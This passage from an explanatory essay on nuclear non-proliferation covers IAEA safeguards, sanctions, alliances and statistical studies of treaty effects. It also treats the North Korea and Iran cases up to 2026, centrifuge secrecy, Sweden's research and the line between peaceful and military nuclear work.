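material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions) − (removals + closing stock).

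The result is rarely zero, because some material sticks to pipes and no measurement is perfect. Inspectors look for a gap too large for these causes to explain. They count fuel rods, weigh containers and take samples, and between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that reveal tampering.

The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Inspectors aim to check unused plutonium and highly enriched uranium about once a month, because a country could quickly turn them into a weapon. They check low-enriched fuel less often.

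The obvious weakness of this system is that a country can leave a whole plant out of its declaration. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors while thousands of Iraqis worked on a secret enrichment programme, partly at the same site. The IAEA learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which countries disclose more, including research and manufacturing related to the fuel cycle, and inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that reveal how far somebody has enriched uranium. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force.

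### Suppliers, sanctions, allies and regional zones

Inspectors can report that a country is cheating, but they cannot stop it. Other parts of the regime are meant to make a bomb harder to build, penalize countries that seek one, or make having one less necessary.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, now has 48 members. They keep agreed lists of reactor parts, enrichment equipment and materials that they export only under certain conditions. Since 1992 the main condition has been that the buyer accepts inspection of all its nuclear activities. The group made an exception for India in 2008, which shows that a large member can get the rules relaxed.

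Sanctions come from the Security Council or from individual governments. In 1976 and 1977, the United States passed laws threatening to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without full safeguards, but it has not applied them consistently. It stopped aid to Pakistan under these laws in 1979. Two years later it resumed aid because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and Pakistan went on to build the bomb.

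Alliances give some countries a substitute for their own nuclear weapons. The United States has promised to defend its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia, if necessary with nuclear weapons. It can also threaten to withdraw this protection if an ally tries to develop its own weapons. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the mid-1970s, American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole security relationship, and South Korea cancelled it. Taiwan stopped similar work under American pressure, first in the 1970s and again in 1988.

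Countries in Latin America, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia have set up regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. Members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons or let anyone else station them on their territory, although the NPT allows such stationing. The zones now include more than 100 countries. Most had no plans for a bomb, but Argentina and Brazil, which both had secret enrichment programmes under military rule, are important exceptions. After civilian governments took over in the 1980s, they opened their plants to each other, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991 and brought the Latin American treaty into force on their territory in 1994. They had settled the main question between themselves before Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

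### How many countries stopped?

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them then, and nine have them now: the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT, plus India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal. Comparing today's total with Kennedy's figures slightly overstates the regime's success, because he was arguing for a test ban and describing what could happen if diplomacy failed. Still, no country has built its first bomb since 2006.

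Counts of the countries that considered a bomb and stopped depend on what qualifies as a programme. Many researchers use the definitions that Sonali Singh and Christopher Way proposed in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004). Philipp Bleek updated the list of countries in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017).

| Stage | What qualifies | Countries since 1945 |
|---|---|---|
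| Exploring | Leaders authorise a study of the option, or defence agencies take part in the research | 31 |
| Pursuing | Cabinet-level decision to seek a bomb, or work on technology useful only for weapons | 17 |
| Acquiring | A first nuclear explosion, or possession of a weapon | 10 |

Twenty-one countries looked into nuclear weapons and never acquired them by the broadest definition, but only seven did by the stricter one: Brazil, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan. The stricter count excludes Sweden and Switzerland, although Sweden did serious design work in the 1950s and 1960s. Neither count includes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which never ran a weapons programme but had Soviet warheads on their soil in 1991. Russia kept the launch codes, and the three countries sent the warheads there.

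### A programme abandoned and a treaty broken

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It enriched uranium at a plant near Pretoria, completed its first device in 1979 and eventually had six bombs, with a seventh unfinished. Its government feared Soviet influence and Cuban troops in the region, and apartheid had left it without reliable allies. By 1989 the Cubans were going home under a settlement and the Cold War was ending. President F. W. de Klerk, who wanted to end the country's isolation, ordered the weapons dismantled. Some historians think he also wanted to keep them from a black majority government.

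South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, after taking its bombs apart, and de Klerk revealed their existence in 1993. IAEA inspectors then went through years of operating records to check that the plant had produced no more uranium than South Africa had declared. The treaty had not prevented South Africa from building the bomb, since the country had stayed outside it, but it gave the country a recognised way to return to non-nuclear status, which inspectors could verify.

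North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors, but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It claimed to have separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had done so several times. North Korea refused a special inspection of two waste sites and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

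North Korea froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States, in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was legally valid.

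The inspectors noticed the false declaration within months. The problem was enforcement, because China did not want its neighbour to collapse and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, points out that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. This is only narrowly true of North Korea, which was already separating plutonium while it was a member.

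### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Countries that sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may be the ones that did not want a bomb anyway. Suppose that, out of 100 countries, the 80 with no interest in nuclear weapons sign a treaty renouncing them, while the other 20 stay out and five of those build a bomb. A quarter of the non-members and none of the members would then have proliferated, even though the treaty had changed no country's behaviour. Sweden was close to being one of the 80. By the time it signed the NPT in 1968, its politicians had largely turned against a bomb because it would have taken resources from its conventional forces and faced opposition within the governing party.

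The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments. After accounting for that inclination and for other influences such as security threats, they found that NPT members were still less likely than non-members to seek nuclear weapons. According to a CSIS summary, they suggest two reasons: inspections reduce uncertainty about what other countries are doing and so make cheating riskier, and a treaty commitment strengthens opponents of the bomb at home.

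Earlier results had been mixed. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 quantitative studies found that membership was associated with less proliferation. The article also examines whether statistics can settle the question, and there are good reasons to doubt that they can. Almost every country is now a member, so few non-members are left for comparison. A country's willingness to join other treaties, such as environmental ones, may reveal little about whether it privately wants nuclear weapons. The treaty could also restrain non-members by making suppliers more careful, or restrain members only because their rivals joined too.

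The number of programmes is also small. About ten countries have begun seriously pursuing a bomb since 1970, and three of them (Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea) succeeded. If the treaty halved the rate at which countries started, it prevented about ten programmes and, at the same rate of success, about three new nuclear powers. That is far fewer than Kennedy feared, although the true figure could be higher, because each new nuclear power gives its neighbours a reason to build a bomb too.

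The IAEA's board has formally found six members in breach of their safeguards obligations: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. But a larger number of technically capable members, such as Japan, Germany and Canada, have stayed within the rules for decades.

### Sanctions, alliances, cost and domestic politics

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, found that sanctions had deterred new nuclear weapons programmes but had been ineffective in halting those already under way. Miller argued that counting only the programmes sanctions stopped therefore understates their effect. Once the American threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, leaders could consider it before starting a programme. Those who depended on the United States for trade or protection had the most to lose, and mostly never began. The governments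 that went ahead were isolated ones that sanctions could hardly hurt, so sanctions against them seldom worked. Miller tested this argument with data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

Scholars who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum for research on international security, largely accepted his account of sanctions. The account is hard to test, though, because a deterred programme leaves little evidence. South Korea and Taiwan are useful cases because they had already started programmes when American policy hardened, and their records show officials weighing what they stood to lose. For a country that never started one, researchers can only infer that the threat of sanctions mattered.

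Miller's argument also implies that a target must be able to escape sanctions by giving way. In a paper for an American think tank, Miller (2019) recommended making relief prompt and meaningful, and sometimes lifting sanctions imposed over other disputes. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 partly in return for such relief. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons.

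Alliances explain much of the restraint in Europe and East Asia, where many of the countries most able to build a bomb are under American protection. They explain less about the restraint of Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral. Britain and France built bombs despite their alliance with the United States, but both had begun before the NPT existed, and France doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris.

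Cost kept many poor countries from building nuclear weapons, at least at first, although Pakistan and North Korea went ahead despite their poverty. Cost does not explain why several rich industrial countries that could have built a bomb by the 1970s did not. Technical difficulty and bad management also slowed several programmes. Libya, for example, bought centrifuges on the black market but never got them working on any scale.

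The political scientist Etel Solingen emphasises domestic politics in *Nuclear Logics* (2007). In her account, leaders whose support depends on exports and foreign investment avoid the bomb because it would frighten off trading partners, while leaders who rely on self-sufficiency and nationalism have less to lose. Her account fits the contrast between South Korea and North Korea well. In Australia, party politics made the difference. Prime Minister John Gorton signed the NPT reluctantly in 1970 and wanted to keep the nuclear option open. A new Labor government ratified the treaty in 1973.

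These explanations overlap. Governments base sanctions on evidence from inspectors, and an American ally that builds a bomb risks both its alliance and its fuel supply. The treaty by itself probably accounts for a modest part of the restraint. It does more when combined with American power, because it gives other countries an agreed definition of cheating. The evidence for sanctions is stronger than the evidence for the treaty alone, because researchers can trace how pressure led South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programs.

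### Disarmament and the failed conference of 2026

The regime has restrained the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, but not weapons research by countries that already had them. Kristensen and Korda report that most of the nine nuclear-armed states deployed new nuclear-capable systems in 2025.

Non-nuclear countries have complained about this at review conferences for decades. The conference in New York in April and May 2026 ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Earlier conferences had also failed, but Elbahtimy, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three in a row had never failed before. He thought the delegates had come remarkably close to agreement. A final document requires consensus, so a single objection can block it.

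Observers disagreed about who was most to blame. *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), a statement issued that day by the Arms Control Association, an American campaigning group, says the conference apparently failed over references to Iran's nuclear programme that the United States insisted on including. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament. The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

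It is uncertain how much such failures affect a country's decision to build a bomb. Scheinman (2021) describes a long dispute over whether slow disarmament weakens non-proliferation. Some governments see it as bad faith that frees other countries from their side of the bargain, while others think countries decide according to the threats they face. The size of the superpowers' arsenals was not why North Korea, Iraq and Libya sought weapons. Slow disarmament may matter more indirectly, by making non-nuclear countries less willing to accept stricter inspections or enforce the rules against others. The treaty's legal obligations continue whether or not a conference produces a document.

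### Iran, inside the treaty and out of sight

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970. The IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, which Iran denies. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Trump took the United States out of that deal in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

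In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, starting a 12-day war that the United States later joined. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear facilities were attacked again.

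The missing material is now the main worry. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. If Iran enriched it further and decided to build bombs, that would be enough for roughly ten, using the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms per bomb. Inspectors have been unable to verify the stock since the first attacks. They also do not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the bombing started. The only site they have inspected since June 2025 is the power station at Bushehr.

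In September 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three, with Russia and China voting against. New sanctions are unlikely because both countries can veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran denied any breach. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes its foreign ministry spokesman as saying that it had refused access because of the American and Israeli attacks. Later that month Iran's president said that it would accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). But in November Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the United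 States was threatening its nuclear sites.

The attacks reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, at least for a time, but they also ended the monitoring that had produced the figure of 440.9 kilograms. Outsiders knew how much near-weapons-grade uranium Iran had before June 2025, but afterwards they had to guess whether it was under rubble, in tunnels or somewhere else. The loss of monitoring makes it much harder for governments to tell whether Iran is building a bomb, and it may outlast the damage to the plants.

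Iran was still a party to the NPT in late November 2026, but its politicians were openly discussing leaving. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the country's supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the treaty and to develop the deterrent they needed, Xinhua reported. On 23 November RIA Novosti quoted the head of a parliamentary committee as saying that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the leadership. Withdrawal would end Iran's obligation to accept comprehensive safeguards. It would also give Iran's enemies a reason to attack again, which may be why the leadership had not yet decided.

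### Allies reconsider

American allies have also begun to talk more openly about nuclear weapons because of Russia's war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. Donald Tusk, Poland's prime minister, told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should look into opportunities related to nuclear weapons. The crown prince of Saudi Arabia, an American partner without a formal alliance, said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible.

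None of these governments has announced a weapons programme. European governments have mostly sought more protection under other countries' nuclear weapons. A SIPRI researcher quoted by DW cites Finland and Sweden as countries that once supported disarmament from outside NATO and have drastically changed their nuclear policies since joining. Under NATO's sharing arrangements, the United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries whose pilots train to drop them. Britain plans to join with 12 American aircraft, and Russia is preparing to station nuclear weapons in Belarus. Critics argue that sharing breaks Articles I and II, but the United States answers that it keeps control of the bombs.

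An ally that went further would have to leave the NPT or cheat. South Korea gets about 30 per cent of its electricity from reactors and imports the fuel for them. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) argues that this sort of dependence encourages restraint, because it makes sanctions costlier and weapons work easier to detect. The threat of sanctions is only as strong as the United States' willingness to impose them on an ally, and Pakistan's experience in the 1980s suggests that this willingness can disappear when it needs the ally's help.

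## Can peaceful nuclear research be separated from weapons research?

The NPT protects peaceful nuclear research and forbids making weapons, so governments have to decide where peaceful research ends and weapons work begins. Since the 1950s they have tried asking for promises of peaceful use, permitting only defensive research, keeping a technique secret, and abandoning a technique.

### Reactors in exchange for a promise

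In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear technology share it for peaceful purposes through a new international agency, which became the IAEA in 1957. His initiative, Atoms for Peace, reversed the American policy of near-total secrecy. The United States and other suppliers built research reactors abroad, provided fuel and trained foreign scientists. Recipients promised to use this help only for peaceful purposes. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, governments also released much of the chemistry of reprocessing.

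Eisenhower presented Atoms for Peace as a way to share civil nuclear technology and prevent the spread of weapons. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, adds that it was an attempt to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, draw public attention away from its military uses and shape the new world order.

Canada agreed in 1956 to build a research reactor, CIRUS, near Bombay, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised both countries that it would use the reactor peacefully, but neither agreement provided for international inspectors. CIRUS could make enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year. It was larger than the research reactors that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had thought safe to leave to individual nations. India then built its own reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium. On 18 May 1974 it set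 off a device under the Rajasthan desert that contained plutonium from CIRUS.

India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied that it had broken its promise. Other countries had taken the idea of peaceful explosions seriously enough to provide for them in the NPT. But a nuclear explosive for digging canals works the same way as a bomb and differs only in its purpose. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach, and it cut off nuclear cooperation after the test. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the work, said the device had been a bomb.

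Iran received similar help while it was an American ally. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann recounts in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that between 1957 and 1979 the United States exported a research reactor, enriched uranium to fuel it, and hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive material. From 1988 to 1992 Iranian scientists secretly practised extracting plutonium from uranium they had irradiated in that reactor. Civil programmes also trained North Korean scientists in the Soviet Union and South African scientists in the United States, giving them knowledge that the suppliers could not take back by cutting off fuel.

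### Swedish research on protection

Sweden tried to separate protective research from weapons design within a single military laboratory. Its National Defence Research Establishment had studied nuclear weapons since 1945, and in 1948 it made the first of five technical assessments of how to produce them. In 1958 it offered the government two programmes, one to design a bomb and the other to learn how to protect Swedes from nuclear attack. The governing Social Democrats were divided over whether Sweden should have a bomb, so the government approved only the protective research. It called its policy "freedom of action", which meant postponing the decision without ruling out a bomb.

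Much of the research needed for protection against nuclear weapons was also needed to design them. How deep and strong a shelter must be depends on the blast, heat and radiation it has to withstand, which depend on the power of the bomb. To judge how powerful a bomb an enemy could fit into a shell or a small aircraft, scientists had to work out how explosives compress plutonium and how quickly the chain reaction then grows. A bomb designer needs the same calculations. The laboratory could therefore learn a great deal about designing weapons while truthfully telling the government that it was studying protection.

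By 1968 Sweden had a nuclear programme that could produce weapons within a few years, according to the historian Thomas Jonter's *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (2010). Sweden had learned how to make a bomb despite the ban on weapons research, but the ban had left it without a plant to produce plutonium in quantity. The civil programme turned out to be an obstacle to such production.

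Swedish planners originally hoped that reactors would generate electricity and make plutonium for weapons as a by-product. Miller describes why this plan failed. The reactors needed heavy water, which Sweden had bought from the United States, and using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of the two countries' cooperation agreement. A reprocessing plant would have made no economic sense as a civil project until about 1975. By 1963 the programme's officials had concluded that reactors using ordinary water and enriched American uranium would be cheaper. Such reactors produced plutonium less suited to weapons and came with American inspections. The United States kept the fuel cheap to encourage this choice.

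Jonter also gives weight to public opposition and to growing international support for non-proliferation. Sweden signed the NPT on 19 August 1968, and Jonter notes in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019) that the country had by then become a leader of the disarmament movement. Three decades later, Swedish officials still had to establish what the old research had involved, so the nuclear inspectorate, SKI, commissioned Jonter to search the archives. SKI planned to include his history, *Nuclear Weapons Research in Sweden*, in the country's declaration to the IAEA.

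### The secret of the gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous compound of uranium so fast that the heavier uranium-238 tends to collect near the wall, leaving a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235 near the centre. One machine separates very little, so operators connect many in a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly enriched gas to the next.

Enriching uranium to 4 per cent for a power station takes roughly three-quarters of the effort needed to enrich it to 90 per cent for a bomb, measured in the industry's standard units of separation. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms for every atom of uranium-235, while fuel enriched to 4 per cent contains 25, so a plant that makes this fuel has already removed most of the unwanted atoms.

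The Manhattan Project stopped developing the centrifuge, partly because its trial machines kept breaking down. After the war, two captured scientists, Gernot Zippe and Max Steenbeck, solved many of the problems in the Soviet Union. Once Zippe was free to leave in 1956, American intelligence agents persuaded him to come to the University of Virginia, where he reproduced his machine in an unclassified project.

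At first, American officials let most centrifuge work stay open. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's rule, set out in a memorandum on *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*, design work would become secret only once it had succeeded to the point that it could reasonably be used to produce large quantities of uranium-235.

In February 1960, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology* (1960) warned that 20 to 30 foreign countries might soon be able to build and run a production plant. Union Carbide, which managed the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden would need about five years to produce weapons material, a country such as Brazil six and a half, and a country such as Egypt eight, with outside help (Burr, *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, 2015). A small centrifuge plant would also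 be much easier to hide than one using gaseous diffusion, the established method, because it would need about four megawatts of power rather than hundreds or thousands.

By 1960, the United States was asking West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to make their latest centrifuge research secret. Kleemans, who has studied secrecy in early Cold War physics, contrasts this with 1946, when the Netherlands and Norway asked the United States for classified information.

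Few of the people involved expected secrecy to work for long. British experts pointed out that anyone could build an inefficient centrifuge using public information. The Germans feared that secret research would look like a weapons programme, which they had promised not to have. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that controlling the technology might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". The four governments reached an informal agreement in 1960 and 1961, although leaks about the talks had by then put the centrifuge on the front page of *The New York Times*. The United States kept tight controls at home, and in late 1966 only 495 Americans were cleared for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information.

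The secrecy agreement did not prevent civil use of the centrifuge. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands developed it together, and it became the world's main method of enrichment, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp recount in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. But secrecy did not stop A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor, from stealing designs and taking them to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

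Other countries did not need spies to develop centrifuges. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, used the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries to argue that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could withhold. He also interviewed technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In one of his examples, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people in the early 1960s learned to make every component and ran a working cascade within 15 months, by his account, which the National Security Archive reproduces.

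Kemp concludes that the technical barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s. He thinks the remaining difficulty is managing a research programme, and that this is why Libya and possibly Iraq failed. He has strong evidence of what a competent team can do, but it does not show that secrecy was useless. Pakistan stole designs and then needed secret purchasing networks for parts, which suggests that the controls hindered it. It is still disputed whether Khan's help gave Iran a real head start.

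### Giving up plutonium fuel

In the early 1970s, American companies planned to reprocess used fuel on a large scale. They expected uranium to run short and wanted plutonium for breeder reactors, which make more fissile material than they consume. American leaders reconsidered after India's test. President Ford announced in October 1976 that reprocessing should not go ahead unless the world could overcome the proliferation risk. In April 1977, President Carter deferred it indefinitely and refused federal support for a nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina.

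The government gave up a civil technology it could have used, because of what others might do with it. Carter hoped to set an example, but said he was not trying to impose the policy on countries such as France, Britain and Japan, which had less energy of their own.

| Country | After 1977 |
|---|---|
| United States | President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no company has run a commercial plant since |
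| France | Expanded its plant at La Hague, took in foreign fuel and put the recovered plutonium into its power reactors |
| Britain | Approved a new plant at Sellafield in 1978, opened it in 1994 and closed it in 2018 |
| Japan | Persuaded Carter to let it run a pilot plant in 1977, then began a large plant at Rokkasho in 1993 |

France and Britain already had nuclear weapons, so reprocessing gave them no new military option, and both earned money by reprocessing fuel for foreign customers. Japan had no nuclear weapons, but it imported nearly all its energy and saw plutonium as a way to reduce that dependence. It needed American consent to reprocess its fuel because the fuel had come from the United States. The United States also organised a study of the nuclear fuel cycle by some 60 countries, several of which suspected that the Americans simply wanted to stop them from reprocessing. The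 study concluded in 1980 that technical measures alone could do little to stop a determined government from building weapons.

The United States seems to have lost little by the deferral. Uranium proved plentiful, and breeder reactors were expensive. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American campaigning group, says that burying used fuel costs less than reprocessing it. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho was due to be completed in 1997, but by 2024 its owner had postponed completion 27 times. Britain accumulated about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium and decided in 2025 to prepare it for disposal instead of using it as fuel.

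The deferral's effect on proliferation is harder to judge. The three countries with the largest plans did not follow its example. But in the same years Washington was pressing poorer or more dependent countries not to buy reprocessing and enrichment plants, and it could hardly have argued that such plants were unnecessary while opening one itself. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary reviews American efforts in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan and thinks optimism about such persuasion is misplaced. Miller views much the same record more favourably, finding that the United States wholly or partly succeeded each time in blocking an export or attaching stricter safeguards. For instance, France withdrew from its contract to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant, although West Germany did sell Brazil enrichment technology.

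### Able to build a bomb, and not building one

Sweden in 1968 was an early example of nuclear latency, having the materials and skills to build a bomb fairly quickly without having built one. Latency is now common. The political scientist William Spaniel writes that more than five times as many states could develop nuclear weapons as have done so. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that most of the countries that mastered the centrifuge, including Italy and Sweden, did not go on to build weapons and seemed satisfied to have the capability in case they needed it one day.

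Japan has gone furthest towards being able to make nuclear weapons without making one. It owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. That is enough for about 5,500 bombs, using the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb. Plutonium from ordinary power reactors is less convenient for weapons but usable. Yet the industry that produced this stock has opposed a Japanese bomb. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese nuclear officials objected even to discussing one, because the discussion might endanger their plans to reprocess spent fuel. A weapons programme would probably also end the uranium imports on which Japan's reactors depend.

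Kemp attributes such restraint mainly to economic and security ties, while Spaniel emphasises bargains in which rivals offer concessions to a state that could build a bomb. Both explanations concern motives, which can change faster than an industry can. Kemp still considers a world of capable but unarmed states much safer than one in which those states have arsenals under military control.

### Do civil programmes lead to weapons?

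Political scientists' two best-known statistical studies of this question appear to contradict each other. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) compiled data on more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful use. He found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. He argues that assistance makes a bomb cheaper and more feasible, so a government is readier to try for one when a crisis comes.

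Miller asked more narrowly whether countries that generate nuclear electricity are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He examined every country in every year from 1954 to 2000, then compared the weapons programmes.

| Miller's measure | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme (power reactor operating) | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme (reactor operating or under construction) | 0.51% | 0.20% |
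| Weapons programmes that succeeded | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of seeking a bomb in which the country faced American sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The differences in the first two rows go in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Countries with reactors are also richer and more industrial, which itself makes a bomb easier to build. After Miller controlled for these differences, having a reactor in operation or under construction multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, but this effect was not statistically significant. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

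The last two rows support his explanation that a civil programme makes weapons work easier to detect and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. However, intelligence agencies tended to overestimate the danger from countries with reactors. In 1977, when Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over their nuclear research, most said that Taiwan had to accept them. They expected reactors to soon supply half of Taiwan's electricity, and the United States controlled the fuel.

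Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited power, because weapons programmes are rare. His yearly rates are based on only about 15 programme starts. Just one, Argentina's, came in a country with a power reactor already running, and scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb. One or two more cases would have changed the top row of the table considerably. The success rates are just as sensitive to single cases. Miller counts North Korea as having no energy programme. Counting it as having one would raise the success rate for countries with energy programmes from 44 to 50 per cent and lower the rate for those without from 38 to 29 per cent.

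The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann studies nuclear assistance, including research reactors, while Miller studies only nuclear power programs. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller argues that a link between weapons and nuclear knowledge of any kind would be close to true by definition, since nobody can build a bomb without some. The plutonium for India's test came from a research reactor, so the test illustrates Fuhrmann's point without refuting Miller's.

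They do disagree about nuclear power itself. Fuhrmann found that nuclear energy agreements, analysed separately, were also associated with more weapons programmes. This may partly be because governments that already want a bomb have good reason to ask for civil help. Knowledge and research equipment probably make a weapons programme somewhat easier to begin, while a working power industry that depends on imports gives a government more to lose by continuing one.

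Miller attributes the weak link between nuclear power and weapons largely to policy. Governments expected reactors to spread weapons, so they attached inspections and threats to them. His result is therefore a poor argument for relaxing those controls. Lovering and Tariq (2026), in *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports*, rely on the controls when they call the danger from new small reactors highly overstated. They note that more than 30 countries have nuclear power stations but only nine have weapons, and that most newcomers will import their fuel instead of enriching it. They are too confident that inspectors would catch any secret work, since Iraq hid a large enrichment programme through the 1980s. In a George Washington University report (2024), researchers urge the United States to weigh nuclear power against other low-carbon energy sources with fewer security risks.

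### Who draws the line

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that "hard lines" separate peaceful from military nuclear technology. A power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, two processes that they say have no peaceful purpose. Röhrlich disputes this kind of claim on historical grounds. She writes that most proliferation crises centred on disagreements over where the line was, and that governments set the thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiation.

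The historical record favours Röhrlich's view. France fuels power stations with reprocessed plutonium, while the United States deferred reprocessing as too dangerous. India and Canada interpreted the same promise of peaceful use in opposite ways. Swedish ministers ordered that research on protection against nuclear weapons be kept separate from research on weapon design, but their scientists did calculations that served both. Officials made centrifuge research secret when they decided that the technology worked well enough.

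A country that imports its fuel and has no reprocessing plant is much further from a bomb than one that can enrich uranium, whatever either intends. Restrictions on enrichment and reprocessing plants therefore give more warning of a weapons program than restrictions based on knowledge or declared purpose. But Article IV of the NPT contains no such restrictions, and many governments regard enrichment as part of their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

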